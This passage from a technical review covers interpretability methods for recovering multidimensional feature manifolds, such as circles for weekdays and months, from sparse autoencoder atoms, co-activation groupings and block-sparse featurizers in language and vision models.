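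In real layers, curvature and intrinsic dimension tend to rise together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds for which they could set the two separately. For manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how quickly the error fell with dictionary size, and curvature only 9%. This fits the tiling arithmetic, in which each extra dimension increases the number of features needed for a finer tiling. Curvature explained 51% of the differences in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

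These results help explain why larger dictionaries may bring little improvement at some layers, but they don't show what the extra atoms represent. Zaher and colleagues describe the shape of all activations at a layer together, not the manifolds of separate concepts, and they don't count features. Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes also received different amounts of training. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate the error that would remain however many atoms were added.

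Gurnee and colleagues directly tested how dictionary size affects the division of one known manifold, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar receptive fields, including the same gradual widening at higher counts. The researchers call this division "in some sense canonical" and conclude that the runaway tiling in the allocation model doesn't occur here. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiles, because counts can't go below zero. If they are right, the result may not extend to circles such as the days of the week, which have no natural starting point.

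Their main dictionary has ten features for this curve, which lies mostly in a six-dimensional subspace. Ten features are too many to count as capture under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, but a non-negative code with two atoms per dimension would use twelve. Tiling can therefore be about as compact as a global code when a curve bends through several dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also found some splitting, with three features responding to roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters. One was active for lines of any width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the end of the line. These features divide combinations of count and width rather than dividing the count more finely, much as SpaDE's points divide combinations of temperature and day. A larger dictionary could therefore use many more atoms on a familiar manifold even if no atom covers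 a narrower range of the original variable.

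## Grouping dictionary features back into manifolds

When a trained SAE has divided a manifold among many atoms, a researcher can try to identify which atoms belong together and study them as a group. This requires no labels or new training. The researcher can group atoms by their directions or by which ones are active together. Both methods have recovered known manifolds, but both can also split a manifold or join unrelated concepts.

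### Clustering atoms by direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped atoms by the cosine similarity of their directions. They reasoned that an SAE could reconstruct a circle from two atoms that are active everywhere on it, but that the sparsity penalty discourages this. A large SAE should instead learn many atoms spread around the circle. Neighbouring atoms then point in similar directions, so a chain of similar pairs connects the whole circle. Atoms for unrelated features should be nearly perpendicular to the circle.

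Their method has three steps:

1. Cluster the atoms by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, encode many activations, set the coefficients of all other atoms to zero and decode. Drop any activation for which no atom in the cluster is active.
3. Run PCA on these partial reconstructions and look for a shape, either by eye or with a statistical test.

The method worked on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, where the two clusters matched the two planes. This was an easy case because each data point lay on only one circle, whereas a real activation is a sum of many features.

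For GPT-2-small, Engels and colleagues divided the roughly 25,000 atoms of a layer 7 SAE into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard way of splitting a network of similarities. Their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for that method, so they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each of the about 2,700 connected pieces as a cluster.

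In some GPT-2 clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay on circles in the right order. Mistral had similar clusters for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component represented intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone. The Mistral clusters also contained related words, with "winter" between December and January and a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday.

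Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by hand and found nothing else that was clearly multidimensional. They don't know whether their clustering missed other manifolds, whether they failed to recognise some, or whether few exist.

### Testing whether a cluster is one feature

A cluster whose reconstructions fill a plane may still consist of two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. The feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent:

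$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

Latitude and longitude would be an example if knowing one told us nothing about the other. The feature is a mixture if $b$ is exactly zero on some of the inputs, so that those points lie in a lower-dimensional space:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0<w<1.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b=0$, and the two terms assign probability to different points. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active at a time. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is irreducible.

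Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b).$$

Mutual information measures how much one part tells us about the other, so a low score means that the feature is close to separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points $f$ that fit in a narrow band around a line:

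$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big).$$

A high score means the feature is close to a mixture. In a plane, they computed the first score by trying 1,000 rotations and the second by using gradient descent to find the best band, with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

They ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $(1-M_\epsilon)\,S$, averaged over several planes of principal components. The cluster for days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the scores moved months to 105th but hardly changed the other two ranks. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which clusters to inspect first, but a high rank does not prove that a cluster is a manifold.

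The scores are also a poor test of whether a circle is continuous. If points are spread evenly around a circle, the best band lies along its edge and contains about 22% of them. If the data are instead seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon, a band through two corners contains 29%. Under the strict definition, the seven points are a mixture and therefore reducible, but their score is not very different from a continuous circle's.

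### What the circles do in arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it has circles for both days and months.

They then edited the activation at the token for the day or month. They fitted a linear map from its first five principal components to a circle, with each day at its own angle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. The circle edit usually worked better than replacing the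 five components, but the comparison is uneven because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day.

The plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as the plane of a circle fitted directly to the prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing in the SAE plane made the new answer's logit exceed the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, without refitting, the same SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This suggests that the SAE plane is more general than the one fitted to these prompts.

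These edits show that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they add by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the ordinary sum for the month question, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. The sum appeared at layer 18, but the circle for the answer was not reliably present at the last token until layers 22 to 25. A cluster can therefore show how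 a model stores its inputs and still be the wrong basis for describing its computation.

### Seven points or a ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their SAE reconstructions formed seven separate clumps. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

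Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same pattern, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict a train's departure hour, moving the weekday's activation along the circle had almost no effect. An equally large edit in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

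They also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as one would expect of seven separate states. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change. Bhalla and colleagues saw smooth changes between days when they steered at layer 19, but smooth steering in a later layer doesn't show that earlier layers represent the values in between. Seven local features may therefore describe the model's weekdays better than a continuous angle, even though the circular order of the days is real.

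### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the directions of atoms do not show which atoms belong to the same manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the manifold, and these atoms can be perpendicular. For example, the atoms in the exact four-atom code for a circle are 90° apart, so no two have a cosine above zero, and a cosine threshold of 0.5 would put each in its own cluster. Neighbouring atoms spaced evenly around a circle reach a cosine of 0.5 only when there are at least six atoms.

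If the atoms tile the manifold, atoms for distant stretches may not point in similar directions either. Clustering can still join them through the atoms in between, but one wide gap splits them into separate clusters. Engels and colleagues' method therefore works best when an SAE divides a manifold finely, and tends to fail when the SAE represents it compactly.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the atoms into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Atoms in a group don't need to have similar directions, so the method could in principle group the four perpendicular and opposite atoms. However, any two atoms span a plane, so a group is informative only if it has more atoms than dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the number of atoms with the number of dimensions for clusters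 in published SAEs. The median cluster had 2.18 atoms per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B, counting only the dimensions needed to explain 80% of the variance. These ratios show shared structure but do not by themselves show waste, since a non-negative code may need two atoms per dimension.

An atom may also point in the right direction but almost never be active. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, the decoder sets an atom's direction, while the encoder and its selection rule decide when it is active. A cluster of decoder directions can therefore include atoms that contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

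Directions carry some information about function. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) grouped the atoms of a Gemma-2-2b SAE by how often they were active within the same 256 tokens. These groups matched clusters based on direction far better than chance. But the groups were as broad as "code and mathematics" or "English text", so the result doesn't show that directions can separate temperature from colour.

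### Grouping by activity

The alternative is to look at which atoms are active together. Simply counting how often two atoms coincide is misleading, because an atom that is nearly always active coincides with every other atom. Two atoms may also coincide only because each tends to be active with a third. Bhalla and colleagues address both problems with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, whose many small parts each point up or down and influence one another.

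The first step is to discard the size of each coefficient $z_i$ and keep only whether the atom is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$). The model then gives each pattern of on and off atoms the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between atoms $i$ and $j$, given the states of all the others. We can see this from the odds that atom $i$ is on:

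$$\log\frac{P(s_i=1\mid \text{others})}{P(s_i=-1\mid \text{others})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j.$$

Switching atom $j$ from off to on adds $4J_{ij}$ to the log-odds that atom $i$ is on. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor, and a coupling of zero leaves them unchanged. If two atoms are on together only because of a third atom in the model, their coupling is zero. A shared cause that the SAE doesn't represent, such as the topic of the document, can still produce a coupling between them.

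Fitting the model directly would require a sum over all possible patterns, which is impossible for thousands of atoms. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit each atom's probability of being on given all the others, a standard shortcut called pseudo-likelihood. A penalty keeps the number of couplings small. They then ignore the signs of the couplings and use the Louvain algorithm to find groups of strongly coupled atoms. They run PCA on each group's coefficients and look for a few large components followed by a sharp drop, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

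The signs of the couplings show how the SAE has divided the manifold. In capture, the same atoms are active at every point, so their couplings should be positive. In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold, so one atom's activity rules out the others and the couplings should be negative. In dilution, many atoms overlap, and the signs should be mixed. A method that groups only atoms that are active together would miss a shattered manifold.

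The signs of the couplings are less clear for nonnegative codes. In the exact four-atom code for a circle, neighbouring atoms are often active together, while opposite atoms never are. Four of the six pairs should therefore have positive couplings and two should have negative ones, so this compact code has the mixed signs that are supposed to indicate dilution.

Negative couplings are also hard to detect for rare concepts. Suppose weekdays appear in 1% of activations and each day has its own atom, active equally often. If two of these atoms were independent, we would expect them to be active together about twice in a million activations. Never seeing them together in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that they exclude each other. There are also many pairs to test, more than 500 million in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms.

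A zero coupling implies conditional independence only if every pattern of on and off atoms is possible. A TopK SAE with exactly $k$ active atoms violates this condition, because the states of all the other atoms determine the state of the last one. BatchTopK, which Bhalla and colleagues used for their search in a language model, avoids this strict constraint.

### How well the groups matched known manifolds

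On their synthetic benchmark, Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups that matched the true manifolds, and reconstructions from these groups had the right shapes. The groups were clearest when the SAE allowed about 8 to 16 active atoms, but capture was best at four. The SAE that represents each manifold most compactly therefore isn't necessarily the easiest to group.

For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared five measures of similarity between atoms: the cosine of their directions, the probability that one is active given that the other is, the correlation between their coefficients, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two atoms are active together than chance predicts) and the Ising coupling. They used labelled data to choose the three most important atoms for each of the colour, day and temperature manifolds. A good measure should give high similarity within each set of three and low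 similarity between sets.

Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the three manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them. But the test had only nine atoms, which gave nine pairs within manifolds and 27 between them. It also did not show that the Ising model is worth the extra work, since a simple conditional probability did about as well.

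The choice of atoms may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues chose the three atoms one by one, as in their restricted $R^2$ test, the procedure would have favoured atoms that point in different directions. A fairer test would include many more atoms per manifold and choose them without regard to direction.

The full search used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 atoms. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found a manifold that the researchers had not looked for. This manifold represents epistemic uncertainty in scientific text, from precise measurements to those with large errors. The researchers present it as a hypothesis, so it still needs to be tested with interventions like those Engels and colleagues carried out for days of the week and months of the year.

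To see the shape of a group once it is known, Bhalla and colleagues tried plotting the coefficients directly, decoding only the group's atoms, and projecting the original activations onto the subspace that the atoms span. The projection showed the continuous shape of the days and colours best. It keeps information that the encoder may have discarded, but it can also include parts of other concepts that overlap with the subspace.

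*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a simpler way to group atoms by activity. The method records whether each atom was active anywhere in a text sample, computes the mutual information between every pair of atoms, and keeps the strongest 1% of links. This produced 814 groups of at least four atoms. Mutual information can detect atoms that exclude each other as well as atoms that are active together, but unlike the Ising model, it does not separate direct from indirect dependence.

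### When not to trust a group

An atom may represent more than one concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that such atoms blur the activity pattern used to infer the groups. Louvain makes this worse by putting each atom in exactly one group. For example, if an atom responds to the last digit of both years and prices, the year group, the price group or both will be incomplete. It helps to check whether a group's atoms are also active on text unrelated to the proposed concept.

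Concepts that merely occur together can also form a group. An atom for snow and one for December will often be active in the same document, even if they belong to different manifolds. Measuring activity at each token instead of over a whole document reduces this problem. A researcher can also write sentences that vary the month and keep the weather fixed, and check which atoms change.

Groups may depend on the threshold. When Engels and colleagues varied the minimum cosine for the Mistral SAE, a low value joined all the atoms into one cluster and a high value left each atom in its own cluster. The weekday cluster was fairly stable across a range of values in between, and the number of neighbours per atom hardly mattered. This check is easy for a known manifold, but when the manifold is unknown, a group that appears at several thresholds is a better candidate than one that appears at only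 one, though a group for a broad topic can also be stable.

Dilution is the hardest case because its mixed couplings may not form clear groups. It is also what Bhalla and colleagues mostly found in Llama-3.1-8B. They call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", and consider it the best option only until SAEs treat geometric objects as their basic units. Goodfire also doubts that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient way to find manifolds, and is developing architectures for this.

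## Learning blocks of directions instead of single directions

A dictionary can also learn its groups during training, as blocks of $b$ directions that switch on and off together. Fel and colleagues call such dictionaries block-sparse featurizers. On artificial data, these featurizers recover known manifolds better than an SAE does, even when a researcher groups the SAE's atoms afterwards. But some manifolds still split across two blocks, and a block that contains a whole curve identifies only the flat space in which the curve lies.

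### Counting blocks instead of atoms

An activation contains only a few of thousands of possible concepts, but a point on a circle usually needs both of its coordinates. A limit on the number of active atoms restricts both concepts and coordinates. If coefficients may be negative, two perpendicular atoms can reconstruct every point on a circle, but they count as two toward the limit. An atom that fits only a short stretch of the circle counts as one, which leaves room for another concept. Fel and colleagues therefore expect an SAE with a tight limit to tile the circle with such atoms.

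Block sparsity limits the number of concepts and leaves the coordinates free. A dictionary of $G$ blocks reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat x = zD = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g,$$

where the rows of $D_g$ are the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ holds the activation's $b$ coordinates in that block. The penalty counts the blocks with any nonzero coordinate:

$$\lVert z\rVert_{2,0} = \#\{g : \lVert z_g\rVert_2 > 0\}.$$

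This penalty follows from the additive mixture of manifolds and a few further assumptions. Suppose that each manifold lies in the subspace of one block, whose directions are perpendicular and have length one. With probability $1-\pi$ the block is off and $z_g = 0$. With probability $\pi$ it is on, and $z_g$ is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball $\mathcal{B}_R$ of radius $R$. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, because it combines a spike of probability at zero with a flat slab elsewhere. The activation is then $zD$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. By Bayes' rule, the most probable code minimises

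$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - zD\rVert_2^2 - \sum_g \log p(z_g).$$

Each inactive block adds $-\log(1-\pi)$ to this expression, and each active block adds $-\log\big(\pi/\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B}_R)\big)$ wherever $z_g$ lies in the ball. Switching on a block therefore costs a fixed amount, and position costs nothing. After multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants, we get

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert x - zD\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B}_R)\Big).$$

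The rarer a concept is, the more its block must improve the reconstruction to justify activating it. The exact value of $\lambda$ means little because the derivation compares a probability at zero with a density elsewhere, so the result depends on the units of length. In practice, researchers fix the number of active blocks or tune the penalty. The penalty also depends on the choice of slab. For example, a Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared length of each active block.

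The penalty can depend on the length of a block's coordinate vector but not on its individual coordinates, because the choice of axes inside a block is arbitrary. Suppose a point has the coordinates $(0.6, 0.8)$ in a two-dimensional block. If we rotate the axes so that the first one passes through the point, its coordinates become $(1, 0)$, although the activation hasn't changed. The sum of the absolute coordinates falls from 1.4 to 1 and the number of nonzero coordinates falls from two to one, but the length is still 1. A penalty on the sum or the count would therefore favour some axes over others.

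### Three designs without a ReLU

Finding the best set of active blocks is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. The vanilla design computes the coordinates with a free linear encoder, $xW$ plus a bias, keeps the $k$ longest blocks and sets the rest to zero. It also limits the size of each decoder block so that rescaling a block can't change its rank in the selection.

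The Grassmannian design, named after the mathematical space of all subspaces of a given dimension, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. It keeps the directions in each block perpendicular and computes

$$z_g = \gamma\, x D_g^\top,$$

where the single number $\gamma$ corrects the overall scale. The length of $z_g$ is then proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. The $k$ active blocks are those whose subspaces contain the longest projections.

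The group lasso design shortens every block by a learned amount $\theta_g$ and switches off those that are already shorter than $\theta_g$:

$$z_g \mapsto \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert z_g\rVert_2},\,0\Big)\,z_g.$$

It also penalises the sum of the block lengths. Unlike the other two designs, it allows the number of active blocks to vary between activations.

None of the three uses a ReLU, because non-negative coordinates would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane. SMixAE, a dictionary that Francel (2026) developed for language models, also has multidimensional units, but it first passes the activation through a variant of the ReLU. In an artificial test by Fel and colleagues, SMixAE explained 71% of the variance in each manifold's contribution on average. Removing the ReLU variant and selecting the longest blocks separately for each activation raised this to 85%.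 This suggests that avoiding the ReLU matters, but Fel and colleagues report only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

### Tests on artificial mixtures

The test used 128 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Their embedding dimensions added up to nearly 240, so superposition was unavoidable, unlike in the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues. Each data point was the noiseless sum of four points, each from a different manifold. For each manifold, Fel and colleagues found the block whose activity best predicted the manifold's presence, then measured what share of the variance in the manifold's contribution that block alone could reconstruct.

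This $R^2$ averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three designs. A least-squares fit given the true subspaces of the active manifolds reached 0.99. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53, even though it was scored on the best-fitting atoms for each manifold, using as many atoms as the manifold had embedding dimensions. As with restricted $R^2$, an SAE with a low score may still hold the rest of the information, spread over other atoms.

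The results also use each method's best settings. For example, the vanilla design did best with four active blocks, which is the true number of active manifolds, but nobody knows that number for a real activation.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports an independent test on two similar datasets, one where the concepts occurred independently and one where some tended to occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian design, with 256 blocks of three directions and four active blocks. They also compared it with an SAE whose atoms they grouped after training, to see whether learning blocks works better than the grouping methods in the previous section.

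| Method | Independent concepts ($R^2$) | Correlated concepts ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When the concepts were independent, the blocks did only moderately better than the best grouping method. Their advantage grew when concepts occurred together, because grouping by activity tends to merge such concepts.

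Individual manifolds varied widely around the average of 0.77. Some needed one block to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8, some needed two, and others had not reached it with eight. Which manifolds split depended partly on the random starting point of training. Every manifold fitted into one block in at least one of ten runs, so no shape was inherently too difficult. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent splitting, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every manifold split.

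Two blocks that share a manifold usually divide its subspace into nearly perpendicular parts, instead of covering different stretches of the curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the manifold at about the same time, became more similar for a while and then moved apart. The researchers suspect that each block improves most on the variation that the other misses, but they don't fully understand the process. As a remedy, they changed the selection rule to skip any block that overlaps too much with a longer one already chosen. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

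They also found splitting in real image models. They trained blocks on Meta's DINOv3 and OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with text. Removing blocks affected the features they represented, but most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. Editing a single block in a real model may therefore change only part of a concept.

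### How large a block should be

Reconstruction keeps improving as blocks get larger, so it cannot be used to choose the block size. Fel and colleagues therefore measured description length, the number of bits needed to state an activation to a chosen accuracy. A larger block leaves less of the activation unexplained but has more coordinates to encode, so the total number of bits can be lowest at an intermediate block size.

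To choose an accuracy for the comparison, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked how well linear probes still worked. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the $R^2$ fell below about 0.8, while depth estimation required about 0.9. At an $R^2$ of 0.8, the Grassmannian design had the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. These were shorter than the SAE's for every number of blocks and every number of active blocks that the researchers tried.

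The other designs gave less clear results. For the vanilla design, the best block size was between one and three, and a block size of one is an SAE with signed coefficients. The group lasso design still worked with the largest blocks but left more of the activation unexplained. The minima were also shallow, and the researchers trust the general advantage of moderate blocks more than any particular size.

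Blocks can save bits because one label identifies several directions. Naming 32 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 96 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 902 bits. However, the comparison with the SAE matches 8,192 atoms against 8,192 blocks, so naming the active units takes the same number of bits for both, and the blocks save bits only by explaining more of the activation. An SAE with as many total directions as the blocks would be a stronger baseline, although it would also need more bits to name its active atoms.

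Another way to choose the size is to make blocks larger than necessary and see how much of the space they use. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank. If $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along a block's principal components, applying their formula to the covariance matrix gives

$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^4}{\sigma_1^4}.$$

A block's stable rank is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and $b$ if it is spread evenly over all $b$ directions. In DINOv3, the average stable rank stayed between two and four, even with blocks of 16 directions. The researchers conclude that the model's concepts are on average roughly three-dimensional. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in the blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that this is because photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world.

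But the stable rank gives very little weight to weak directions. The researchers also computed the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and gives them more weight. By this measure, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 directions used about ten, while group lasso blocks used about three. "Two to four dimensions" therefore describes where most of the variance lies, but it may understate how many directions a concept needs, since weak components can matter too, like the sixth harmonic of the months.

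### Curve detectors

The curve detectors from the first section show how the same manifold can appear as many units or as one. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) described these neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Together, the neurons cover all 360° of orientation, but coarsely and with gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same model and found atoms for orientations that had no dedicated neuron. These atoms filled most of the gaps, but each was still active only for a narrow range of orientations.

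Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of 16 directions. One block was active for curves of every orientation. When they rotated an artificial curve through 360°, the block's contribution to the reconstruction traced a closed loop. They split this loop into Fourier harmonics, the first three of which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°, which may explain why earlier researchers found neurons whose responses repeat every 180°. Fel and colleagues say these neurons respond to the second harmonic. They regard the neurons and the SAE atoms as a fragmented view of one continuous manifold.

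They also checked whether noise could have produced the higher harmonics. They kept the first harmonic of the signal entering the block, replaced everything else with random noise of the same strength, and repeated the analysis. Each higher harmonic then held only about 0.04% of the variance, so noise does not explain the 18% and 12%.

This test doesn't show that the network computes with harmonics, because a population of local detectors is enough to explain them. Any periodic response that isn't a pure sine wave has harmonics, including the response of a narrow detector. Suppose a set of identical neurons covers the circle, and each responds over a range of 90° with a bump shaped like the positive half of a cosine wave. In their combined response, the first four harmonics hold 45%, 31%, 16% and 6% of the variance. In InceptionV1's raw response to the curves, they hold 44%, 26%, 17% and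 7%.

The harmonics and the detectors are two descriptions of the same loop. The block is a single unit without gaps, and it shows the 180° symmetry directly. But the network applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, so the neurons are not artefacts of an analysis method. A researcher who wants to know how the next layer uses orientation can't discard them.

The stable rank can understate the number of dimensions a block uses. For this block, it is about 2.3 if each harmonic's variance is split equally between its two axes, but the first three harmonics alone take up six dimensions.

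### Using blocks in image models

Fel and colleagues looked for blocks that represent lighting, a concept with a known physical cause. They rendered twelve three-dimensional objects while moving the sun around them, then ranked DINOv3's blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. The length of one block's code tracked the amount of light reaching the object, and another block tracked cast shadows. Both blocks were active for all twelve objects, so they represent lighting rather than particular shapes.

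Single blocks also detected the image classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, better than single SAE atoms did. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which fitted the most useful direction inside each block but couldn't do the same for an SAE atom, which has only one direction.

The researchers intervened on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model that generates images from text. They asked it for a picture of a pretzel and held one block at a chosen position during four generation steps. Different positions produced pretzels with different twists and braids. The researchers chose the positions from points that real activations had occupied, which reduced the risk of moving activations into a region the model never uses.

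The researchers fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to the cloud of points in each of the blocks for hats, men and cups of coffee, then generated an image at each grid position. Neighbouring images were similar, for instance in the shape of a hat's brim or the pattern of the milk. The grid's axes had no clear meaning. The images show that position in a block affects the output, but the researchers report no measurements of image quality and no numerical comparison with steering by SAE atoms, so it is unclear how much better blocks are for steering.

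### Other multidimensional units, and language models

Fel and colleagues tested their designs on image models. They suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, where concepts may be hierarchical or unfold over time. Researchers have tried several other multidimensional units on language models, with different assumptions about how concepts combine.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions with a mixture of factor analyzers. Each region $j$ has a centre $\mu_j$ and a few directions of variation $W_j$, so that an activation in that region is

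$$x = \mu_j + W_j u + \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ gives the position relative to the centre and $\varepsilon$ is noise. As with blocks, rotating the axes inside a region changes nothing. The main difference is that the model assigns each activation to one region, with probabilities if the assignment is uncertain. It has the same problem as SpaDE with a "warm Tuesday", which needs a region of its own.

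The method reached an $R^2$ of only 0.38 on Fel and colleagues' artificial mixtures. The score rose to 0.88 when they kept the learned directions but allowed several regions to add together. The subspaces were therefore useful, and the low score came from the rule for combining them.

The method did much better on real language models. Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered broad topics such as films or emotions. On tests of locating information in a model, the method beat large SAEs, and on five of eight tasks it also beat a strong method trained with labels. Moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model better than SAE features in most settings, often scoring about twice as high on the researchers' measure.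 These steering results support using regions as targets, but are weaker evidence about the directions inside them. They also show that a method can be useful in practice despite a poor score on an additive benchmark, since real activations may not follow the benchmark's assumptions.

Bilinear autoencoders use curved functions of the activation instead of flat subspaces. In the version that Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe, each unit multiplies two linear read-outs:

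$$f_j(x) = (l_j^\top x)(r_j^\top x).$$

Sums of bilinear units can describe circles, cones and other quadratic shapes. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is constant on any circle around the origin. The squared length of a Grassmannian block is also a sum of squares, so a combination of bilinear units can compute it. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in the activation, so it can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

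This approach lets researchers find candidate subspaces from the autoencoder's weights alone. Dooms and Gauderis looked for units that interact strongly, combined them ten at a time, and extracted the three most important directions. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, they found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They inspected about 50 candidates by eye, and roughly half had some nonlinear structure. They left interventions to future work, so these shapes are still hypotheses about what the model uses.

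Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. They assume that some features exclude each other (if the previous word is *the*, it can't be any other word) and that a network stores such alternatives in one shared subspace. Activations projected onto a subspace with just one such group lie close together, because each holds only one of the alternatives, while mixing several groups creates many combinations and spreads the points out. The method therefore rotates the axes to minimise the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in every subspace. It starts with small subspaces and merges two of them if they remain strongly dependent, so their sizes depend partly on the data.

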